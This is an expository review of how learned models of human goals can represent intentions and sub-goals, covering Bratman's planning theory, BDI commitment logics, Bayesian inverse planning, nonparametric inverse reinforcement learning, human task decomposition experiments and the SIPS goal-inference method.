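# Representing human intentions and sub-goals in learned models of human goals

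## Intentions, desires and the usual way of modelling goals

A learned model of human goals is a computer model that estimates what people are trying to achieve from what they do or say. Engineers build such models so that robots and software assistants can help people who have not stated everything they want. Psychologists build similar models to explain how people understand each other. The estimate is usually either a single goal, such as reaching a certain place, or a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation according to how much the person values it.

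People also make plans. They build a plan out of smaller aims, leave parts of it open, and stick to it when something else looks slightly better. Philosophers call the attitude behind such a plan an intention and distinguish it from a desire. To desire an outcome is to want it, and one person can have conflicting desires, such as wanting a week by the sea and wanting to save money by staying at home. An intention is a settled plan to do something, which guides further planning and which the person tends not to reconsider.

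To represent intentions, a model of human goals must be able to represent plans that are partial, stable and nested. It also matters whether the model learned that structure from data or its designers wrote it in by hand, and how well it predicts what people do.

### Bratman's planning theory

Much of the work on this subject takes its idea of intention from Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford. He treated intentions as elements of partial plans of action in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), then summarised the theory and extended its account of stability in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992).

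Before Bratman, philosophers usually began with intentional action. When a man raises his arm to signal for a cab, his intention seems to consist of wanting a cab and believing that the gesture will bring one. If the same approach is applied to the future, an intention to fly home on Sunday is also some combination of desire and belief. Bratman started with intentions about the future and asked what they do for the people who have them.

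A woman decides in March to spend a week of May in Lisbon, but she has not chosen a hotel or thought about how to get there from the airport. Her plan is partial because it fixes some steps or ends and leaves the rest for later. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the theory into a design for artificial agents and distinguished two ways a plan can be incomplete. A temporally partial plan covers some periods and leaves others empty, as when she has plans for Tuesday but none for Wednesday. A structurally partial plan fixes an end but leaves the means open, as when she has decided to stay in Lisbon but has not chosen a hotel. Older planning programs also produced structurally partial plans, but only as drafts of a complete plan. Bratman and colleagues wanted agents that act on a plan while it still has gaps.

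The Lisbon plan is nested as well. She needs a flight and a place to stay for the week, and she has to pick a district and compare prices to find the place to stay. Each of these is a sub-goal, an intermediate state that she aims at as a means to a further goal. What Bratman calls means-end coherence requires her to fill in sub-plans at least as far as she believes the plan now needs. She can coherently have no hotel in March, but if she believes that Lisbon's hotels fill up weeks ahead, still having none on the eve of the flight is a fault in her planning. An intention therefore creates problems for later thought and determines which options are relevant to solving them.

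Her plans must also be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, so her intention filters the options she considers. If a friend proposes a walking tour in Scotland for the same week, she normally rules it out without weighing it, because it conflicts with a settled plan. She rules out a charming hotel in Porto too. She still uses her desires to weigh the options that remain, comparing two hotels in Lisbon on price and location in the ordinary way. In Bratman's own example, he intends to fly home on Sunday evening and needs to get to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend, so he compares a cab with a bus for speed, convenience and cost.

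Partial plans are also easier to keep consistent with other plans, because they can leave the means open. Bratman and colleagues point out that a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but it need not conflict with a plan merely to buy the book, since one could use a credit card.

Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions in advance rather than deciding everything at the moment of action. The first is that deliberation takes time and attention, and a decision made on a free evening in March lets careful thought guide what happens on a hurried morning in May. The second is that people need to coordinate, both with others and with themselves at other times. The traveller's sister can arrange to meet her, and the traveller can ask for leave, because both can count on the trip. Bratman and colleagues allow that an idealised agent with unlimited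 computing power might recalculate at each instant which available action has the highest expected utility. A real agent needs time for this calculation, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change before it finishes.

### When to reopen a settled plan

A plan that its owner reviews every hour saves no thinking, and nobody can rely on it. Intentions therefore need commitment, the tendency to persist even when a fresh calculation would favour something else. How much commitment they need is contested. Donald Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report" on what looks desirable given present knowledge. If he is right, once the reasons for the Lisbon plan change, there is no presumption in favour of keeping it.

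Bratman replies by distinguishing the changes of belief that can follow a decision. If the traveller learns that she cannot get to Lisbon, she must reconsider, or reopen the question of whether to keep her intention, because nobody can rationally intend what she believes she cannot do. If she learns of one more attraction in Lisbon, she has nothing to rethink. The difficult cases fall between these two, as when fares to Seville drop by half. Bratman gives the example of a theatregoer who finds the tickets more expensive than expected, or who hears on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. In such cases a fresh comparison might favour the alternative, but making it takes time and effort. The Lisbon decision is now tied to leave dates and the sister's arrangements, and the traveller would have to check Seville against all of them. If switching would not gain her enough to justify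 that effort, she does better to keep her plan.

She usually cannot find out which situation she is in without doing some of the rethinking. Bratman therefore looks to habits. People seldom deliberate about whether to deliberate, and instead rely on dispositions to notice some things and ignore others. He considers such a habit reasonable if its expected long-run effect on satisfying the person's rational desires is good enough, and keeping a plan out of a reasonable habit is then reasonable too. But he adds that when it is obvious to someone that she would do better to change course, even allowing for the effort of rethinking, she should reconsider unless she has some special reason to distrust her own judgement.

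Gregory Kavka invented a puzzle that tests this limit. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, truly intends to drink an unpleasant but non-lethal toxin the next afternoon. The money arrives that morning, before the toxin is due to be drunk. Edward McClennen argued that a resolute person should form the intention and then drink, since a policy of sticking to such plans earns the million. Bratman disagrees because, by the afternoon, drinking brings only sickness, as the person can see. But he conjectures that the case is different for a machine. A designer can choose an artificial planner's policy for reconsidering plans by its long-run results alone, and may build in a stubbornness that a reflective person could not justify to herself. If he is right, a rule for sticking to plans that works well in an artificial planner may describe human planning poorly.

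The design by Bratman and colleagues shows where such a rule would sit. One component proposes means to ends that the agent has already adopted, and another proposes options in response to changes in the environment. A compatibility filter lets options through to deliberation if they fit existing plans. An override mechanism runs in parallel with the filter and selects some incompatible options for further consideration, which reopens the plan they conflict with. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option triggers the override and bold when it does not.

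Their example is a repair robot called Rosie, who arrives with a replacement tube to fix a dead video display. If she finds that the contrast knob is off, reconsidering her plan is worthwhile, because turning a knob takes far less effort than fitting a tube. If she finds that the old tube is repairable, and that repair is only slightly better than replacement, weighing the two options takes more effort than the switch is worth. No setting of the override avoids both wasted deliberation and missed opportunities, since reducing one tends to increase the other. Bratman and colleagues left the setting to the robot's designer.

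### Commitment in logic

Computer scientists soon wrote these ideas down as logic. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), specified an agent's commitment by stating when it can drop a goal. A 1994 survey of agent theories gives their central definition. An agent has a persistent goal to bring about p if it has the goal that p eventually becomes true, believes that p is not true now, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that p has come about or that p never will. An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal to believe it is about to do the action and then do it. The belief condition rules out doing the action by accident.

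In this construction, intention is defined in terms of goals, beliefs and time. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, instead treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire (hence BDI). They model the future as a tree whose branches are the agent's options. Goals select some of the futures that the agent believes possible, and intentions select some of the futures that fit the goals. An agent can intend to have a tooth filled and believe that this always involves pain, without intending the pain. Rao and Georgeff also define three commitment strategies.

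| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | The trip to Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | she believes she has achieved it | She holds to the plan even after learning that she cannot get there |
| Single-minded | she believes she has achieved it, or no longer believes it possible | She gives up if she cannot get there; cheap fares to Seville change nothing |
| Open-minded | she believes she has achieved it, or it is no longer among her goals | She gives up once going to Lisbon stops being a goal |

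An agent may also mix strategies, for instance by being open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal comes close to single-minded commitment.

The definitions are exact, but they describe people only to a limited extent. A single-minded traveller ignores even the largest bargain. An open-minded one drops Lisbon when it stops being her goal, but the axiom does not determine when that should happen, which Bratman's habits of reconsideration were meant to explain. Rao and Georgeff wrote that their classification is not sufficient for describing realistic rational agents. They also noticed that their first theorems, on which a committed agent eventually believes she has succeeded, hold even if she never acts on her intentions. The logic in this form contains no probabilities, so an observer who has watched half of somebody's journey cannot use it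 to work out how likely each destination is.

### The standard model

Most research on inferring goals starts instead from the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP models step-by-step choice with four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each action in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends on the present state and action, not on how the person reached that state.

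Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used MDPs to model how people infer where someone is heading. The mazes were simple and set on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The state consists of the positions of the agent, the walls and the possible goals. The agent can stay put or move in any of eight directions. Staying put or moving straight costs one unit, moving diagonally costs √2, and the costs stop once the agent reaches the goal, so the best plan is the shortest path.

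People do not always take the shortest path, and the model needs room for error. Baker and colleagues, like many others, supply it with the softmax rule. For an agent in state s with goal g, the probability of action a is

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b, g)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. Q(s, a, g) is the expected total reward of taking action a and then continuing towards the goal. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. With two actions whose values differ by one unit, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3. A model of this type, in which a person chooses at each step the action with the highest expected total reward, usually with some noise, is a reward-maximising model.

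An observer can run the model backwards. Inverse planning means asking which goal would make the observed actions most likely, given a model of how people plan, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The first factor on the right comes from the softmax rule. The second is the prior, the observer's belief before seeing any movement. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same idea to infer a whole reward function from observed behaviour.

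Suppose the traveller has reached Lisbon and is walking to one of two hotels, A and B, which the observer thinks equally likely. At each of three corners, she takes a turning that has probability 0.6 if she is going to A and 0.3 if she is going to B. The three turnings together have probability 0.6³ = 0.216 under A and 0.3³ = 0.027 under B, so the posterior probability of A is 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.027), or 8/9. Each turning doubles the odds of A, so the observer's confidence in A rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 4/5, then to 8/9. If the observer had initially thought B four times as likely as A, the posterior probability of A after the same walk would be 2/3.

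The prior also encodes assumptions about how goals are structured, and Baker and colleagues compared several. In the simplest, the agent pursues one fixed goal until she reaches it. Another lets the goal change after any action with a fixed probability, γ. At γ = 0 this is the same as the fixed-goal version, and at γ = 1 only the latest step counts, which in the hotel example would return the probability of A to 2/3. A third allows a sub-goal on the way to the final goal, with a set prior probability. Baker and colleagues specified these structures by hand and described them as first approximations.

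### Does a model of goals need intentions?

Nothing in this model represents a decision already made. The traveller's choice in the spring, before she has paid for anything, shows this with invented values. In March, Lisbon is worth 10 to her and Seville 9. With β = 1, the softmax rule gives Lisbon a probability of 0.73, and she chooses it. In April, fares fall and Seville rises to 10.5, so Lisbon's probability drops to 0.38. The probability is the same for a second woman with the same tastes who has never chosen a destination, because both are in the same state with the same rewards. On Bratman's account, they differ. If the burden of rethinking is greater than the half unit the traveller would gain by switching to Seville, she has good reason to go ahead with Lisbon, whereas the second woman has no plan to go ahead with.

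Noise widens the gap. If the traveller chose afresh every day at the March values, she would have about a 4% chance of picking Lisbon ten days running. Real holidaymakers do not waver like that. The fixed-goal version of inverse planning prevents this by holding the destination constant, but then no bargain, however good, could change it. In the changing-goal version, the goal changes with probability γ whether or not a better offer has turned up.

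A defender of the standard model can reasonably reply that a modeller could add the earlier decision to the description of the state, or add a switching cost, a fixed penalty for changing goals, to the reward. The reward can also include penalties for the effort of rethinking and the sister's disappointment. If the state includes everything the person has done so far, then for any behaviour there is a reward function that reproduces it, such as one that gives one unit for what she does next and nothing for the alternatives. On this view, a rich enough reward function makes it unnecessary to model intentions as a further mental state. Bratman's point about limited reasoners does not count directly against the model, because a modeller who only wants predictions need not care whether people carry out the calculations.

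Some philosophers also doubt that intentions matter as much as Bratman claims. Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, holds that intentions should play a far more modest role in the theory of practical rationality and that actions should play the main one. Bratman's own theory also limits the role of intentions to some extent, since it grounds the authority of plans in their overall contribution to satisfying rational desires.

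The defence is right about what MDPs can express, but it is less useful to someone who has to learn the reward function from limited behavioural data. A reward function flexible enough to fit any behaviour makes no predictions until someone restricts it, and a state variable that records "has decided on Lisbon" already represents an intention. A switching cost captures one part of Bratman's theory, the resistance to change, but does not by itself lead an agent to search for a hotel or dismiss the Scottish walking tour without considering it.

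Leaving the decision out can also distort what the model learns about desires. Suppose the traveller flies to Lisbon in May, when Seville was the better bargain. An observer who explains this by rewards alone will conclude that she likes Lisbon more than she does. An assistant trained on that conclusion might book Lisbon for her again next year, even though she would have preferred Seville and went to Lisbon only because she had made up her mind early. How often such errors occur depends on how far people stick to chosen goals, which researchers have tested with navigation experiments, and on how much of their persistence (continuing with a goal, whatever the cause) is due to commitment. If the traveller had already bought a non-refundable ticket, for example, an ordinary reward-maximiser would have kept to Lisbon too.

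The case for modelling intentions rests on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people want, as well as on prediction. In an online forum exchange about hierarchical planning, one researcher argued that part of the alignment problem is representing human concepts accurately, including the tasks, goals and reasons for acting that people treat as means or as final ends. The researcher cited Bratman's point that people explain what they do by their intentions, and concluded that models of human intention seem very important. The proposal was to treat people as hierarchical planners, who plan a task in outline and work out the details of each part when they reach it, and to use Bayesian inference to recover their goals and sub-goals.

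The other participant asked whether such a model could learn from racing-game data that a bad driver had wanted to win. They also worried that drawing on Bratman's philosophy might focus too much on what human planning really is and too little on which models are useful. Another concern was that an environment complicated enough to make hierarchical planning attractive is likely to make full Bayesian inference hard. The researcher agreed that inference over large spaces of possible goals is not tractable in general, but was encouraged that people seem to manage it when they share a culture and therefore have similar expectations about what others want. The researcher expected the problem to be harder, for both humans and machines, when the observer and the person observed have different assumptions about how goals and tasks divide into smaller ones.

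## Finding sub-goals in observed behaviour

Baker and colleagues specified in advance where their agents' sub-goals could be. An observer of everyday behaviour seldom knows this, and usually does not know how many sub-goals there are. For example, a shopper walks past hundreds of products, and her route alone does not show which ones she came for. Several research groups have therefore built models that divide a record of behaviour into sub-goals and estimate their number from the same record.

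### Sorting actions into groups

Traditional inverse reinforcement learning fits one reward function to everything a demonstrator did. If she visits several places in turn, that function has to be complicated. If she also ends where she began, a simple reward for each location cannot explain why she left. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed sorting her actions into groups and explaining each group with a reward function that has a fixed value at one location, the sub-goal, and is zero everywhere else.

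The data are pairs of a state and the action the demonstrator took there. In the model, she picks a sub-goal before every action, then chooses a move towards it by the softmax rule. The observer has to work out how many sub-goals there are, where they are, and which sub-goal each action served.

"Nonparametric" here means that the prior puts no upper limit on the number of groups. The prior is the Chinese restaurant process, named after an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables. Each new customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already sitting there, or starts a new table with a probability proportional to a constant η, the concentration. If customers stand for actions and tables for sub-goals, then for action number i

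P(existing sub-goal j) = n_j / (i − 1 + η)

P(new sub-goal) = η / (i − 1 + η),

where n_j is the number of earlier actions in group j. Suppose nine actions have split six and three between sub-goals A and B, and η is 1. The tenth action then has a prior probability of 6/10 = 0.6 of belonging to A, 0.3 of belonging to B and 0.1 of starting a new group.

The direction of the action then changes these probabilities. Suppose the tenth action has probability 0.1 if the demonstrator is heading for A, 0.8 if she is heading for B, and 0.2 on average over all the places where a new sub-goal might lie. Multiplying these by their priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.06, 0.24 and 0.02, and dividing by the sum gives about 0.19, 0.75 and 0.06. B is now the most probable explanation, even though A has twice as many of the earlier actions.

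No computer can check every possible grouping of a long record, since even ten actions can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Michini and How use Gibbs sampling, which improves a guess by repeated small random changes. The program starts with all the actions in one group. In each round it draws a new sub-goal for every group, favouring locations that make the group's actions likely. It then removes each action from its group in turn and reassigns it, using probabilities like those just worked out. Over many rounds, the program spends most of its time on the most probable groupings. To save computation, the program draws sub-goals only from locations that the demonstrator visited, which assumes that she reached every sub-goal.

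Michini and How tested the method on a grid of 400 squares with simulated demonstrators. One demonstrator headed for three sub-goals in turn. The method found all three locations within 100 rounds, though its assignment of some ambiguous steps to sub-goals had not settled. When a single reward function had generated the behaviour, the method did about as well as three established algorithms. When the demonstrator looped through four sub-goals and back to the starting point, the method recovered all four, while the established algorithms never learned to reproduce the demonstrator's choices. These tests show that the method can recover sub-goals from behaviour that has them, but not that people behave this way.

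The number of sub-goals the method finds depends partly on the data and partly on η, which the designer sets. For 100 actions, the prior mean is about 5 groups if η is 1 and about 24 if η is 10. A long record of actions can outweigh the prior, but with a short one, the designer's choice of η may determine the number found.

### Using the order of actions

The restaurant prior depends only on how many actions each group contains, so shuffling the actions makes no difference to it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) showed that this makes the model a poor predictor. In the example above, the model would give A, B and a new sub-goal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 even if the demonstrator had just turned towards B. The model also has trouble distinguishing noise from a change of intention. A single odd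 step during a steady walk to A is probably a slip, but the evidence for that is in the steps just before and after it, which the prior ignores.

Šošić and colleagues changed the prior so that a sub-goal assignment depends on the demonstrator's situation. One version groups decisions by where she makes them, which suits a person with a fixed objective, while another uses the timing of her decisions and suits a person whose intentions change. They report that their approach significantly outperformed the 2012 model on every task they tried. It also brings the model closer to Bratman's idea of a stable plan. In the 2012 version, the demonstrator picks a new sub-goal before each action and keeps the same one only by chance or because of a favourable position. The timing version makes actions that are close together in time likely to share a sub-goal, but this is a statistical tendency, and the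 model includes no reason for it.

*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) used the restaurant prior to group whole paths instead of single actions. Each path comes from an ordered sequence of sub-goals on the way to a destination, and the person pursues each sub-goal until she reaches it, then starts on the next. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, this is blind commitment. The designers built this persistence into the model, which learns how many sequences there are and what each contains.

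One experiment compared the model's inferences with people's in a simulated warehouse. Workers delivered items to one of three destinations, and each job had one or more lists of required items. Workers could also pick up extra items if this added no steps to their route, so passing through an item's square did not prove that the item was on a list. For each of 22 jobs, 29 American adults each watched eight paths and inferred how many lists the job had and what was on them.

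The model's probabilities correlated with the proportion of participants choosing each list at r = 0.973. A version that analysed each path separately reached 0.644. A rule that treated every item on a path as intended reached 0.495, and one that counted how many paths contained each possible list reached 0.267. The 0.973 correlation is partly due to easy cases, because each job allowed 63 possible lists and participants could presumably rule out most of them. However, the other methods were tested on the same lists and did much worse.

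Combining paths matters most when nobody makes a detour. One job had two lists, with item 1 on one and item 3 on the other. Every path was an efficient route to the destination, so no single path showed that the worker wanted either item. But if a worker who didn't need item 1 would pass it on half her trips, the chance of her passing it on four trips in a row is only 1 in 16, so coincidence soon becomes a poor explanation. Both the participants and the model identified the two lists. The model's prior also strongly favours few lists, because Nakahashi and colleagues set the concentration parameter at 0.015. After seven paths with the same list, the prior probability that the eighth has a new one is about 0.2%.

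In a second simulation, a helper watched a worker's unfinished path and fetched an item it inferred the worker still needed. A helper using the sub-goal model scored almost as well as one that knew the true lists, even after seeing only a few earlier paths. Nakahashi and colleagues described their scenarios as extremely simplistic compared with real human behaviour. They also noted that people probably choose a sequence partly for its efficiency, whereas the model's prior depends on how often a sequence has occurred.

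### When many plans lead to the same goal

*Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) examines cases in which many plans can achieve the same goal. In one example, a robot must assemble a key from three parts to open an orange or a green door. The robot starts along a route that could easily continue to the orange door, but it could have collected the orange parts by a shorter route, so inverse planning favours green. Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that people often say orange because they do not think of the shorter route.

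Full inverse planning considers every plan for a goal and estimates how likely the robot's actions so far would be if it were following that plan. An alternative estimates how easily each plan can be predicted from those actions, and favours plans that need little further travel. This has been described as a bias towards predictable plans and attributed to the observer's limited capacity to search.

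In Nakahashi and Yamada's experiment, 47 adults in Japan saw an agent on a grid collect some of the parts for a product, then rated four candidate products on a seven-point scale. The grid contained several copies of each part, so the agent could complete a product in more than one way. Across nine tasks, the average ratings correlated at 0.916 with the predictability model and at 0.765 with full inverse planning. The tasks were designed so that the two models would favour different products, so the gap is probably smaller where the models agree.

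The full model also did worse as the tasks became more complex. Its fit to people's ratings on each task correlated at −0.714 with the number of part types the agent still had to collect (p = 0.03). The predictability model's fit showed no such decline (0.116, p = 0.76). Both correlations are based on only nine tasks. Most participants were closer to the predictability model, but some were closer to full inverse planning. When Nakahashi and Yamada chose the strength of the bias separately for each participant, the average individual correlation was 0.738, compared with 0.513 for the full model. However, they chose each strength using the same ratings they were trying to fit.

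These results show how people interpret an artificial agent. An assistant that copied the bias would interpret behaviour more as a human onlooker does, but might sometimes misjudge the agent's goal. It is harder to say which model would be more accurate for a human actor, because a person collecting parts may also miss the shortest route. The experiment could not test this because no person collected parts.

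### Lists and trees

Michini and How's model produces a set of sub-goals with actions attached to each, and the warehouse model produces an ordered list for a destination. A nested plan also records what each sub-goal is for. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, give the everyday example of turning on the stove as part of boiling water, which is in turn part of cooking pasta. A slightly larger version of that plan makes a small tree:

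- Make a pasta dinner
  - Boil water
    - Fill the pan
    - Turn on the stove
  - Cook the pasta
  - Grate the cheese

The same steps could be written as a list: fill the pan, turn on the stove, cook the pasta, grate the cheese. The list and the tree predict the same actions while everything goes well. If the stove will not light, the tree shows that the cook still needs boiling water, so she may well fetch a camping stove. The list does not connect a camping stove with the step that failed. If her guests cancel, the tree also explains why she might put the cheese away, since she was grating it for the dinner.

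The tree can also represent one of Bratman's structurally partial plans. If the cook has not yet thought about how to boil the water, that branch has nothing beneath it. A list of places already visited has no entry for a step she has yet to work out. The warehouse model has part of the tree's structure, because it places a list of items beneath a destination, but it has no further levels and every list is complete.

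### How people divide tasks

The models so far take sub-goals as given and try to detect them. Other researchers study why people choose particular sub-goals, which could help an observer know where to look. Solway and colleagues started from the fact that badly chosen sub-goals can be worse than none. In their simulation, an artificial agent learned its way through connected rooms much faster if it already had routines for reaching the doorways. With routines for reaching the corners instead, it learned more slowly than an agent with no sub-goals. The doorway routines helped because many routes pass through a doorway, so the agent could reuse the same routine in many tasks.

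They defined the best hierarchy as the one that gives the highest probability to the correct solutions of all the tasks in an environment, averaged over the policies the hierarchy allows. They proved that this hierarchy also permits the shortest description of those solutions and minimises the average number of attempts needed to discover them. The best hierarchy usually divides an environment at its bottlenecks, the narrow links between densely connected areas. The mathematics allows several levels, but for simplicity they worked with hierarchies one level deep.

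Four experiments with undergraduates tested whether people find the same divisions. In the first, forty participants learned a network of locations and prepared to make deliveries in it. In the second, ten participants tended to choose the bottleneck first. The third compared how quickly people judged whether bottlenecks and other locations lay on the shortest route. The fourth used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Solway and colleagues concluded that people seem to discover optimal hierarchies spontaneously. But most theories agree that a bottleneck makes a good sub-goal, so experiments on networks with obvious bottlenecks cannot show which theory is right.

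Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, made the effort of planning part of the choice itself. Their example is someone going from work to the post office who first heads for a familiar café, because the rest of the route is easier to plan from there. For each leg of a journey, the value is

value = −(steps taken) − (time spent planning),

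averaged over the plans that a search method might return. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and 30 units of planning, for a value of −40. The route by the café takes 12 steps, but the two legs together need only 18 units of planning, for a value of −30. The café is then a good sub-goal despite the longer walk, and would cease to be one if planning cost nothing. The theory selects the set of sub-goals with the highest average value over all the journeys that a person might make in the area.

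To test it, Correa and colleagues randomly chose 30 networks of eight locations from 1,676 suitable ones. Each participant learned one network by travelling between locations, which the screen arranged in a circle in random order. During a trip, participants saw only the connections from their current location, but they could study the whole network between trips. They then said which location they would visit on the way from one place to another, which they would set as a sub-goal, and which they would choose for instant teleportation. Of the 952 people who finished, the analysis included the 806 who travelled efficiently enough.

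The table shows how much better each account predicted the answers than random guessing did (likelihood-ratio χ², where higher is better). A location's betweenness is how often it lies on the shortest routes between other locations.

| Account of how people choose | Set as a sub-goal | Visit on the way | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening search | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
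| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Optimal hierarchy of Solway and colleagues | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

How well the planning-cost theory fits depends heavily on the search method it assumes. It does best with iterative deepening, which tries routes up to one step long, then up to two steps, and so on, remembering only the current route. If it assumes that people plan by wandering at random, it does worse than every other account in the table. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the optimal-hierarchy account. That account divides a network into regions, so Correa and colleagues had to decide how to turn the boundaries into sub-goals. The simple betweenness rule fits best. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a shortcut for finding sub-goals that reduce planning.

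The sub-goals people named were only weakly related to the routes they took. Correa and colleagues looked at trips with several equally short routes, where the participant took one of those routes and later named a sub-goal for the same trip. The route was consistent with the named sub-goal 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected from a random choice among the shortest routes, a small but statistically reliable difference.

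Methods that infer sub-goals from behaviour get their strongest evidence from detours, but a location that is useful for planning often lies on a shortest route anyway. Someone who plans her way through a doorway can take exactly the same steps as someone who plans the whole route at once. More data would help only if the sub-goal sometimes affected which route the person took. A prior that favoured locations with high betweenness might also help. Michini and How's experiments instead treated every visited location as equally likely to be a sub-goal.

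### Learning intents that change

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. Hierarchical versions add a hidden variable, often called an option or an intent, that determines which of several simpler behaviours is active. One level of the system chooses the intent and another chooses actions to carry it out. These systems often model changes of intent with a hidden Markov model, in which the probability of the next intent depends on the current one. If an intent has a 0.9 chance of continuing at each step, it lasts ten steps on average. The observer infers the intent from the demonstrator's actions.

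Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, adapted Michini and How's approach for robots that learn from a few demonstrations. One of their tasks is to grip and lock a box, which requires the robot to control its position and the force it applies at the same time. Their program assigns each moment of a demonstration to a skill according to whether the action makes sense as a move towards the skill's sub-goal, which is a region of gripper positions, and whether measurements such as force and distance resemble those from the rest of the skill. Comparing these measurements separates phases of the task in which the robot moves in similar ways but has to apply force differently.

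The program then arranges the skills in a task graph, which shows the orders in which they can occur. The graph also serves as a memory, because the right next step may depend on sub-goals the robot has already reached as well as on its current sensor readings. If the measurements during a later attempt deviate from the demonstrations, the robot looks for a way to recover, and a new demonstration can add a branch to the graph. Willibald and Lee report that their segmentation and error detection outperformed leading methods on force-based tasks with two robotic systems. Their aim was reliable performance, so they did not test whether the skills matched the demonstrator's idea of the task.

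These methods learn more of the structure than the 2012 model did, including the order of the skills and the points where a task can branch. But a task graph describes the ways someone can do the task. It doesn't represent which branch a demonstrator has chosen, and she may have chosen one long before she reaches the branching point.

### Current pursuit and later commitment

Suppose the traveller with plans for Lisbon stops comparing flights to answer a colleague's message, then returns to the flights ten minutes later. A good segmentation program would correctly label the three stretches as flights, message and flights. But while she is writing, the label "answering a message" is correct whether she has decided to go to Lisbon or was only browsing. An assistant deciding whether to hold a fare for her needs to know which is true.

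Šošić and colleagues illustrate a similar case, in which an agent heading for a goal gets distracted and then resumes its original plan. Once the agent has returned, their approach can explain its movements before and after the distraction compactly by attributing them to the same goal. It does not establish whether the agent kept that goal during the distraction or dropped it and later adopted it again.

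Some of these models predict what a person will do next. The warehouse helper could fetch an item before the worker reached it, because it had learned the lists from earlier jobs and the simulated workers never abandoned a list. A hidden Markov model might learn that people return to flights after 70% of interruptions. But like the standard model, it has no record of the decision to go to Lisbon, so it would give the traveller and someone only browsing the same 0.7 chance of returning.

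## Inferring goals from unfinished and mistaken plans

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduces Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which, unlike these programs, keeps a record of the plan a person is following. SIPS models a person as someone who plans a few steps, carries them out and then plans a few more. It infers this unfinished plan along with the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the partial plans intentions, citing Bratman. Of the systems that infer goals from behaviour, SIPS comes closest to representing plans as Bratman described them.

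SIPS also explains mistakes differently from the inverse planning of Baker and colleagues, in which a person knows how good every action is but sometimes takes a worse one. In SIPS, she does exactly what she planned, but she may have planned badly because she stopped thinking too soon.

### A planner with limited search

One test problem is a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. A simulated player moves through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each key works only once, so a player who uses a key on the wrong door can make a gem permanently unreachable.

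In the model, the player has one goal from the start. At each step she does the following:

1. If her plan covers this step and the maze is as the plan anticipated, she takes the planned action.
2. Otherwise, she draws a random search budget, the largest number of situations she will examine before she stops thinking.
3. She searches for a route to the gem within that budget.
4. She adds the route to her plan, even if it stops short of the gem, and acts on it.

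The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard method that explores the most promising situation first. It scores a situation s by its estimated total cost, f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g), where c(s) is the cost of getting to s and h(s, g) is a rough estimate of the distance left to goal g. The player examines s next with a probability proportional to

exp(−f(s, g) / γ).

The number γ sets the amount of noise. In the main tests it was 0.1, which makes a situation that looks one step worse about 22,000 times less likely to come next. Most of the variety in the player's plans therefore comes from the budget and from ties between equally promising situations. The budget averages 38 situations, and its most common value is a little under 20.

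The rough estimate h measures the distance to the gem as if the doors were not there, so a square in front of a locked door can look promising. A player with a small budget may mistakenly walk there and discover that she needs another key only when she plans again. With a larger budget, she might have found this out during the search and fetched the key first.

### Weighing guesses about the goal and the plan

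To calculate the probability of each goal exactly, the observer would have to consider every plan the player could have made at every step. SIPS approximates these probabilities with a particle filter, which keeps a collection of weighted guesses. Each guess consists of a goal and a plan for reaching it, which starts out empty. When the player moves, the program extends any plan that has run out, using the limited search just described. It then multiplies the weight of each guess by how well that guess's predicted situation matches the observed one. The total weight of the guesses that share a goal gives the probability of that goal.

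The match allows for small observation errors. With the paper's setting, a guess that places the player one square away from her true position scores about 3,000 times lower than one that places her correctly.

Suppose the program holds ten equally weighted guesses about the player's goal and plan. In seven, the player wants the yellow gem and plans to keep going forward. In two, the player wants the blue gem and also plans to keep going forward. In the last, the player wants the blue gem and plans to turn back for a key. The probability that the goal is the blue gem is therefore 0.3. If the player turns back, the first nine guesses lose almost all their weight, and that probability rises to more than 0.99.

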